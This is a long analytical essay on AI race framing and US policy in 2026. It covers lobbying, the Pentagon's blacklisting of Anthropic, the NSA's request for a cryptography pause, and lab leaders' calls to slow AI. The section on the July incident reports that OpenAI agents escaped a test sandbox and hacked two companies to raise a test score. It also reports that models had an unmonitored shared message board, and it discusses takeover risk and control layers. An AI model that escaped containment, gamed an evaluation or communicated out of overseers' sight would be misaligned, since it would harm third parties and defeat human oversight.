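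The federal filings also omit advertising, lobbying of state governments and donations to super PACs. Election filings cover donations to super PACs, but donors can make these harder to trace. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly formed Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), and a watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

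Even complete figures would not show that race rhetoric caused the increase, because any of several other changes could have raised spending without it. The labs have grown, and legislators have introduced at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress. In June 2026 the government also restricted new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave each company a good reason to hire lobbyists.

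### Which came first

Companies were using the argument well before Trump made it national policy. At a 2018 Senate hearing after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg warned that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make America "fall behind Chinese competitors". Andreessen Horowitz launched its website against SB 1047 while Biden was president. Some who shaped Trump's AI policy also came from the industry. Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI.

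The timing of OpenAI's requests also suggests that lobbying came first. Lehane wrote that the requests came from the company's Economic Blueprint, except for the copyright section, which updated the Blueprint. OpenAI first published the Blueprint in January 2025, a week before Trump took office, so Trump's executive order on American "dominance" can't have given OpenAI the idea for most of what it requested in March. The company may still have written the Blueprint with the new administration in mind.

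Government rhetoric affected how OpenAI presented its requests. Lehane put a sentence from Trump's order at the top of the submission and quoted Vice President Vance in the first paragraph. In July the administration published the Action Plan. The Brennan Center considered much of it a repetition of lobbyists' talking points. In October OpenAI (2025) told the White House it was pleased that the plan had linked America's lead to chips, data, talent and energy. It also made further recommendations. By then the company and the government were reinforcing each other's accounts.

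This makes it unlikely that government rhetoric created the labs' main demands, but the rhetoric probably encouraged companies to cite China in support of demands they already had. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, described the incentive as "an open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The Senate vote on the moratorium suggests she exaggerated, but lobbyists who believed her would still mention China whenever they could.

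### Sincere advocates

Even Transformer accepts that some of the people who make the China argument sincerely believe it. Chip controls would help Anthropic against Chinese competitors, but Amodei also wants the government to be able to block Anthropic's own models, and he proposed further legislation in November 2026. A company that used China only as an excuse to avoid regulation would not ask to be regulated this way.

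People can profit from a belief they sincerely hold. Leopold Aschenbrenner warned that the free world's survival was at stake, then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. Critics can reasonably point to his financial interest in the arms-race framing, but he may have invested that way because he believed his own forecast.

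## Direct government pressure on labs

In 2026 American officials pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on military use of its models, and asked leading labs to stop a line of research. They cited national security in both cases.

### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

On January 9, Secretary Pete Hegseth sent military leaders a six-page memo setting out the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself. Hegseth described military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He told staff that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting a model to reliably do what people intend. Khlaaf and Myers West, who had criticised weak military testing a year earlier, quoted no official who accepted a safety risk because of a race as openly as Hegseth did.

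Hegseth also turned the language into instructions:

- The newest models should be in military use within 30 days of their public release. Meeting this schedule would be "a primary procurement criterion".
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" could waive any requirement that a statute did not impose. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas where staff should remove "blockers", and told them to weigh risks "as if we were at war".
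- Within 180 days, officials were to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

The 30-day target puts more pressure on the military's checks than on a lab's own checks. The 30 days start at public release, so a lab that tests for two more months before launching is no worse off under the target. But a lab that needs two months after launch to prepare a military version would be at a disadvantage to a competitor that needs three weeks.

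The memo is weaker evidence that race framing produced the demand for "any lawful use". Hegseth justified that clause by saying that companies' usage policies might limit lawful military operations, a concern a defence secretary would have with or without a race. The Pentagon had already made this demand of Anthropic the previous autumn, and the memo extended it to every supplier. Hegseth referred to "adversaries" and "the enemy" in the memo but did not name China.

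### What each side wanted

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history of the dispute, most of which neither side contests. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic's terms for the military already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means letting AI kill without a human decision.

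In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction. Anthropic agreed to drop most but kept those two. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with data about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

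One reasonable argument for the Pentagon's position is that elected officials, legislators and courts already decide what the military may do, and a company that can forbid a lawful operation has a power that nobody voted to give it. Government lawyers also cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But that agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The two disputed limits were only contract terms. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the military used its models, so the limits could not have stopped an operation already under way.

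On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. This contradicted the first threat, which treated the company as too dangerous to use. Amodei answered on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

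On the day of that meeting, Anthropic also published the safety policy in which it dropped its unconditional promise to pause. The shared date is weak evidence that the meeting prompted the change, because Hegseth's demand concerned military uses and Anthropic must have written most of such a long policy beforehand. But the dispute had been running since autumn, so it could still have influenced the policy.

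### The blacklist and the courts

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and wrote that a "woke company" would never dictate how the military fights. His complaint was more about obedience than speed. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military, and the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk on March 3.

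NTD's *Federal Judge Blocks Pentagon's Designation of Anthropic as Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the designation is normally aimed at hostile actors such as foreign intelligence services, and that officials had never applied it to an American company. DW reports that the designation also required defence contractors to certify that they did not use Anthropic's models in their government work.

Anthropic sued, and Judge Lin temporarily blocked the supply chain risk designation on March 26. Her decision left the Pentagon free to buy from other suppliers (Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic*). Anthropic had to bring a separate challenge in Washington. On April 8, three appeals judges there refused to block the designation while the case continued, though they agreed that the case needed a speedy final decision (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to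 block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026)).

On August 27 Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, penalized it without first giving it a chance to respond, and broken the supply chain law. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo that officials wrote after two of the three measures she was reviewing. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could reach into deployed models through a back door, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than comparable models. Its only remaining reason was that officials said they had lost trust in Anthropic because of the company's criticism in the press.

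Lin also concluded that officials did not really fear sabotage, because their actions did not match their statements. The Pentagon kept negotiating after the ban, telling Anthropic "we are very close here", and the government was still discussing using Anthropic's Mythos model for sensitive work. She wrote, "The empty invocation of national security is not a blank check," a line that Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) also quotes.

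In September, after the ruling, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, wrote that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*. The designation probably remained because the Pentagon had used two laws. A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* explains that Lin's March injunction covered one designation and left a broader one, under a different statute, in force.

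### What other labs agreed to

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, who had never raised such concerns. He was trying to make the company give in, so his description of its competitors is not neutral evidence, but several were supplying models. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Google's Gemini was available on GenAI.mil by January 2026 and that another frontier lab was about to join. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* describes plans to put xAI's Grok on classified and unclassified networks.

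A model's presence on a military network doesn't show what contract terms its maker accepted. If officials followed Hegseth's memo, any lab that has signed a contract since early July 2026 accepted a clause allowing "any lawful use", though it could also have negotiated technical safeguards.

Commercial rivalry gave the Pentagon much of its bargaining power. It could threaten to replace Anthropic because other companies sold similar models. A lab that holds out alone loses the contract, and the military may still get a model without the limits. If every leading lab had insisted on the same two limits, Hegseth would have had to accept them, force a company to comply, or do without the best models.

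### The NSA's request for a pause

The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the American government, wanted labs to slow down. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that in private talks that began in the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that their models were progressing faster than expected on mathematics relevant to encryption. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal this work, and the administration asked the labs to pause it.

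The request became public in December, but labs had apparently begun to comply earlier. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that all three companies had paused, and that Anthropic had held off since October and Google had almost stopped in November (Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026)). VandeHei is less certain that every lab complied.

On December 2 the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in current use (PBS News, *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems*, 2026). The agency urged organisations to upgrade their encryption quickly. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that eight technology companies supported that call, but that the public warnings also caused confusion about how serious the danger was.

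OpenAI and Anthropic responded on December 5 with a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). They said that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, had promptly told the government, and saw no immediate threat to the public. They said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and decided not to publish their methods. They were also strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

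They neither announced nor denied a pause. They defended this kind of research, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That sounds like an objection to the NSA's request, although a company can object and still comply. A day later, Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such sensitive work proceeds.

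The secrecy was a change for Anthropic, which in July had published attacks on other cryptographic algorithms in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The NSA's concern may explain the change, but so may the higher stakes, since the July findings did not affect any system in use. On November 30, during its reported pause, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on newer encryption. Either the pause did not cover that research, or Anthropic had finished it before October.

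### Whether stopping helps

Critics of the NSA used the race with China to argue against the pause. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would freely do the research that Americans could not. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If American models have the same lead in cryptography, which nobody has shown, the pause would have used up about two thirds of it.

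If a Chinese lab would have to steal the results, stopping the work leaves it less to steal, but if it could find them on its own, stopping gives it time to catch up and leaves American defenders with less warning. VandeHei describes officials who feared theft, while Soghoian and Goldwasser were thinking of independent discovery.

The NSA also has its own reasons to want control. A code-breaking agency would benefit from seeing new weaknesses in encryption before anyone else, even if China had no AI labs. Geo News reports that the NSA is considering rules that would give it a first look at significant findings and require security clearances for sensitive cryptography research in the AI industry. Reuters could not determine whether these rules would be binding. Binding rules would be the strictest American restrictions on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed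 to control the use and export of many encryption programs.

### Words, contracts and legal powers

The government used several kinds of pressure in these disputes, and the most severe did not get the most from the labs.

| Pressure | Kind of force | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Race language in Hegseth's strategy | Words | No known change in any lab's limits |
| Demand for "all lawful uses" | Contract | Anthropic dropped most limits and kept two |
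| Ultimatum and blacklist | Legal powers | Anthropic kept the two limits and sued |
| NSA's request | Request, with no known legal order | Three labs reportedly paused research |
| NSA's proposed clearance rules | Possibly legal powers | Not yet in force |

The labs received the NSA's request from a government that had made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 in June, so the request doesn't show that words are stronger than law. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, which he doesn't name. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, officials may have caused some of the delays that outsiders attribute to labs' own caution, and a lab that receives a polite request knows the government could block its models if it refuses.

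The NSA's request was also easier to accept than the Pentagon's. It concerned work that the labs themselves considered dangerous enough to report, while the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to permit uses that the company thought unsafe. In securitization theory, a claim of threat succeeds only if its audience accepts it, and the labs had supplied much of the evidence for the NSA's claim. The NSA also approached several leading labs, so a lab that paused was less likely to lose ground to an American competitor, whereas Anthropic had to refuse the Pentagon alone.

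Legal powers may have had more influence on companies that were not in court. Lin found that the measures against Anthropic had chilled speech. A lab that saw a competitor lose government business after criticising officials has a reason to keep quiet about military uses of AI, and perhaps about safety rules in general. The punishment, rather than arms-race framing, would then have changed how labs lobby.

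### The threat that officials name

Hegseth's strategy and the NSA's request pushed in opposite directions, although the NSA is part of the Department of War. Hegseth feared that delay would let adversaries adopt AI faster than the United States. The NSA feared that if American labs continued dangerous work, China would obtain it. Trump saw a different threat in Anthropic, a disobedient supplier, and his remedy was to punish the company.

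Only Hegseth's strategy is race framing in the full sense, because it alone treats slowing down as losing. The NSA was also concerned about a foreign rival, but its response was to stop. Critics are therefore right to worry about officials who fear falling behind, but their prediction fails for officials who fear theft or misuse more.

The technology may explain part of the difference. An army gains from AI by using it widely, while a secret weakness in a code becomes less useful to whoever found it once an opponent knows about it. Officials may have chosen their policies for practical reasons like these, then described the threat in a way that fit those policies.

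Restricting research does not always improve safety. OpenAI and Anthropic study their models' code-breaking ability partly to learn what a model can do before they release it, so a pause could leave them knowing less about a dangerous skill. Clearance rules could also exclude many of the foreign experts American labs employ. One of Reuters' sources said some cryptographers might lose access to their own work.

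## The slowdown debate of autumn 2026

The NSA privately asked for a pause in one field of research. In public, the heads of several leading labs spent the autumn calling for slower AI development in general, while the president and the Speaker of the House kept describing a race with China. This disagreement is useful evidence because labs and officials had mostly used race framing together, which made it hard to tell who was influencing whom. In September 2026, lab leaders argued for caution and officials did not change their account, so we can examine how that account still affected the labs' proposals and conduct.

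### The July incident and the staff letter

Anthropic had suggested slowing down before the accident that made the idea popular. On June 4, it became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. By then, Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and Anthropic warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

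On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. The economic damage was minimal, but Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused training. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, adds that for months OpenAI had trained models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and discovered this only after the hacking.

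By July 28, 1,134 employees of AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a public letter that urged Washington to support an international framework for slowing AI development. Anthropic employed 533 of them and OpenAI 330. The letter also had support from company leaders. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

The signatories wanted governments and labs to prepare for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. One signatory, the policy analyst Dean Ball, said that most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. This makes pacing easier to accept but much harder to check, because a lab could speed up every month and still truthfully say that it was pacing if it would otherwise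 have sped up more.

The signatories said that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by carrying on whatever the others do, although all would be better off if they all stopped. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst whom Mowshowitz quotes at length, wrote that the leading American companies felt trapped with each other and only "to a lesser extent" with China. He proposed an industry body, with narrow exemptions from antitrust law, that could enforce coordinated delays. He would have dealt with China only after the companies had solved their problem at home. Hammond is an informed outsider who does not run a lab, but his view fits the competitor clauses in the labs' safety frameworks, which refer to other developers and not other countries.

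Some people rejected the dilemma. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argued that the danger had become great enough that a lab should stop even if no others did, and that doing so would make it easier for others to follow. In August, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta demanding an immediate pause, and quoted each company's written promise to stop. The promise he quoted from Anthropic dated from 2023, and the company had replaced it six months before his letter.

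### Nine hours on September 12

In the second week of September, an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned, warning of the threat AI poses to humanity, and members of Congress began to demand action. On September 12, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for a slowdown. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly doing the work of building the next generation of AI. The July incident had also persuaded him that a more capable group of agents, misaligned to a similar degree, could cause a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

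He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. They check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because there are legal obstacles to coordination between competitors.
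3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei said he had seen little sense in the pause proposed in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones available then.

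Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gave a timeline of the responses. Amodei published at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Elon Musk, whose SpaceXAI was formerly xAI, wrote "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the direction was right but the details needed work. Musk had warned about the dangers of AI for years, and Anthropic was also a major customer for his data centres, as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*.

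The three men committed to very little in these endorsements. None named a rate of progress, a date or a model that his company would delay. Altman went furthest by promising to admit outside evaluators too. He also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do, though by the end of the month the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

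OpenAI had begun to change its policy before the essay appeared. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, reports that days earlier Chris Lehane had stated the company's support for mandatory national safety requirements and for international work on when development should "slow or stop". Lehane had written OpenAI's March 2025 submission, which offered the government a purely voluntary partnership and cited China in support of every request. Altman now wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness."

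Executives at other companies disagreed. Zuckerberg said that every lab already had the responsibility, the incentive and the ability to move at a safe pace on its own. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which might sell fewer chips in a slowdown, said that market forces were enough and no new laws were necessary. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" but did not want a handful of companies to control it. As Huamani describes their positions, neither Zuckerberg nor Huang based his argument on competition with China. Their objection to coordination would apply even if there were no Chinese labs.

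### A slowdown no longer than the lead

Amodei's proposal is cooperative in form, since he described a danger that rivals share and asked them to slow down together. But in a passage that Berkowitz quotes, he wrote that any slowdown by democracies "will be limited by the lead" that American companies hold over authoritarian governments, chiefly China's. If democracies slowed by more than that, Chinese projects that had not slowed down would pull ahead and create a serious risk to national security.

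The size of the American labs' lead limits how much extra time they can gain for safety work before Chinese labs catch up, and they can choose only how to spread that time. Suppose American labs are six months ahead and Chinese labs continue at their normal speed. If the American labs work at three quarters of their normal speed, they lose a quarter of a month of lead every month, and the lead is gone after two years. At half speed, it is gone after one year. In both cases, they gain six months in total for safety work.

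Amodei believes that an extra "year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But he would limit a slowdown to the length of the American lead over China, and some estimates that circulated during the argument over the NSA's pause put Chinese models only about 90 days behind. If that is right, his limit allows at most about a quarter of the time he wants. American labs could get the rest only if the lead grew or China slowed down as well.

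This explains why a plan for cooperation came with a demand for tighter restrictions on China. On the day of the essay, Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, called on the government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China and to pass a national law on testing models that includes the power to block unsafe ones. Chip controls are supposed to lengthen the lead and so allow time for the slowdown. They may make Chinese leaders less willing to take part in the third step, or more willing if the controls convince them that they can't win. Amodei's argument holds only if at least one of these routes works, either the longer lead or Chinese participation.

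The ceiling is also only as reliable as the measurement of the lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what leading means: on which capabilities, by how much and for how long. Without an agreed answer, anyone who persuades officials that the lead is small also persuades them that there is little time for safety. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that underestimates its lead cuts its safety for no benefit, and Amodei's rule would make all of a country's labs do the same if the country underestimated its lead.

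Amodei had not abandoned the race account. An earlier Anthropic paper, *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, argued that democracies "must lead" in developing AI, and in 2025 he had told ChinaTalk that a country could use part of a lead for safety. By September 2026 he thought the danger was closer, so he wanted to start using the lead that way. His position is milder than strict race framing, because he counts slowing down as losing only after the lead is gone.

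An agreement with China would remove the ceiling, and ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports several levels of ambition that Amodei described for one. He thought the most feasible was a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder to agree on, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He argued that either country would lose little strategic advantage by going from extremely fast to somewhat fast, and compared this to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

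### Replies from Washington

House Speaker Mike Johnson answered on September 15 that "we cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI" because the country would "lose our edge to China" (Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026)). Johnson's answer fits Sanders's proposal much better, because Sanders had asked for a moratorium and Amodei had not.

Johnson cited China as the reason the government should not tell companies to slow down, but a moment earlier he had said of the companies, "If they want to slow it down, they should." These positions are hard to reconcile. If slower development loses the United States its lead, it does so whether a law or a chief executive orders it. Johnson also favoured independent auditors and more transparency, and rejected a transnational agency.

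Sacks took a similar line. He and other technology figures warned that Saturday that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. But late that night he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down on their own, before any law required it. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeal would turn out to be a "bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick. His dare suggests he did not believe that a slower pace meant defeat by China.

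Trump posted repeatedly that week about who would win in AI. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thought Trump's instinct was right. ABC News reported that the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown included the White House's wish to keep its edge over China, competition between the companies, and very large upcoming share sales.

None of these officials threatened a lab for slowing down. In February the government had blacklisted Anthropic for refusing contract terms, which showed that it was able and willing to punish a company for its choices. When Anthropic called in September for the whole industry to slow down, it received hostile posts and then an invitation to the White House. In practice, officials used race framing to oppose legislation and left labs free to slow down.

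### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks suspected regulatory capture, in which an industry, or a company in it, shapes the rules to suit itself. So did the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya, who wrote that Amodei was making the case to "stop open source" and concentrate power in Anthropic. Capture could plausibly work in two ways. If every lab slows down together, the one in front stays in front. Outside evaluators and required tests also cost a start-up more, relative to its size, than they cost Anthropic. Amodei himself promised that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage.

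Unlike Sacks, who feared that the companies would get regulation, Karpf (2026) feared in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that they would be allowed to regulate themselves. He agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but objected that Anthropic was winning that race, preparing to sell shares and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. He concluded that people should take Amodei's writing just seriously enough to stop trusting him with so much power.

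The wish to freeze a lead doesn't explain why OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the plan, since a freeze would keep them behind Anthropic, though all the leading labs might still gain against newcomers and open-weight models. Amodei's later legislative demands also don't fit well with regulatory capture. A company that wanted comfortable rules would ask for one weak federal standard that overrides state laws and protects it from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that in November Amodei asked for a federal law that would leave states free to go further in most areas, and said that complying with it should not shield AI companies from liability. None of this settles Karpf's question of who should decide, since a chief executive may be the wrong person to set the pace for an industry in which he competes, even if he is sincere.

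### The hotline and the White House accord

Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. China and the United States agreed to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November (Xinhua's *Urgent*, 2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News' *China and the US agree*, 2026). Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that AI must develop under human control (*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'*, 2026).

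A hotline is a much weaker measure than the easiest agreement on Amodei's list. It lets one government warn the other when an AI system gets loose, but it doesn't stop anyone from building or using anything. It still puts cooperative framing into practice, because neither side would need it unless an accident in one country could harm the other. Trump agreed to it within two weeks of posting about winning, so race framing evidently didn't prevent cooperation that didn't require slowing down.

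On September 29 Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name follows Trump's new preferred term for AI, which the White House said Xi had also accepted (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). The signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that developers of frontier models should set up:

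1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from getting into other computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

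These are sensible precautions, and they might catch a failure like the July incident. But none of the four limits how fast a lab may develop AI. Zuckerberg and Huang signed the agreement two weeks after rejecting a coordinated slowdown, which suggests that it does little to limit the pace of development. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that laws might eventually follow.

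The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility, while Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". The same day, OpenAI launched products meant to make AI more independent, and The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety concerns that staff raised months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' systems.

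### What the labs had done by December

Anthropic quickly kept its most specific promise. On October 15, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started work with employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic supplied equipment and office space. Anthropic was also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture.

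Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can remove confidential information. The first large test of this arrangement was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which anyone enforcing a speed limit would have to measure. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers."

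That explanation can be read as a concern about pacing, since publishing a faster research method would speed up everyone, or as a wish to protect a commercial advantage. Either way, competition limits how much outsiders can learn, although Amodei had called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. No access agreement would remove the ambiguity of the evidence itself. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it.

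Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had predicted that the arrangement would fail. He argued that METR had too few staff, that many of them were socially close to people at the labs, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it gave METR. He is right about authority, since the bank supervisor in Amodei's comparison has the law behind it and METR does not. But METR did use its right to disclose how much Anthropic had redacted, and a captive evaluator would have been unlikely to disclose this so prominently.

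In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that Congress base a law on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI without people in the loop), and pacing the frontier. The voluntary accord already covered something like the first three, but the government had left out the speed limits and the pacing. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following the framework voluntarily and hoped to formalise them over time.

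He also continued to describe AI development as a race. He called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and restated his third step as talks with China while "holding the line on export controls". Mowshowitz thinks the larger problem is Anthropic's strategy of leading the industry in order to improve it. He believes this encourages other labs to copy its safety practices but also to race it to superintelligence.

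| Amodei's step | What he asked for | State of things by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access at every frontier lab | METR at work inside Anthropic; OpenAI has promised the same; the accord asks for outside auditors |
| Democratic coordination | Common standards and limits on the rate of progress | A voluntary accord on controls, with no limit on speed |
| Global coordination | Agreements with authoritarian governments | An incident channel and a dialogue with China |

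After the September essay, OpenAI paused training for 11 days and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Google sped up its releases, although Hassabis had endorsed the essay. The autumn's launches don't prove that anyone broke a promise, because nobody had promised a particular speed. Altman had said that progress would stay rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and outsiders can't see how fast it would otherwise have been.

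### The incident, the public and the framing

Race framing can't explain why the labs' leaders changed their tone, because the government used it before, during and after the change. The July incident is a better candidate, though it probably influenced OpenAI more than Anthropic. OpenAI had paused training because of it, and Amodei gave it as one of his two reasons. But Anthropic had asked for a way to pause seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the incident, and its stated worry then was that AI was starting to build AI.

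Public opinion best explains the timing. More than 1,100 employees had signed the letter in July, so they were not responding to the later resignation or the uproar in Congress. The chief executives spoke up together on a Saturday 52 days before the midterm elections, when legislators were begging Johnson to keep the House in session to act on AI. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown designed by others. A company could have that motive and also fear its own models.

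The framing affected what the labs asked for. Amodei based his ceiling on the race account, and without that account he could have proposed the full year or two he thought would help. But the labs stayed well below the ceiling. The two recent training pauses at OpenAI whose length is public, in August and September, add up to about 25 days, and the August one covered only one kind of training. Even if China was just 90 days behind, that left most of the allowed time unused. China's progress was therefore not what kept the labs from slowing down more that autumn. The pressure staff described, mostly from other American companies, fits the record better, though a manager might also have wanted to keep some of the lead in reserve.

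The framing's effect on the government's response is less clear. Johnson gave China as his reason for refusing a moratorium, and he may have meant it. But the accord also left independent audits voluntary, even though he supported them. An audit takes some staff time and computing power but slows a lab far less than a moratorium would, so fear of losing to China is a poor explanation for not requiring audits. Trump and Johnson both said that the industry could regulate itself, and that belief would have led them to the same accord even if China had been ten years behind.

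## Is the race account accurate, and what does the cooperative account offer?

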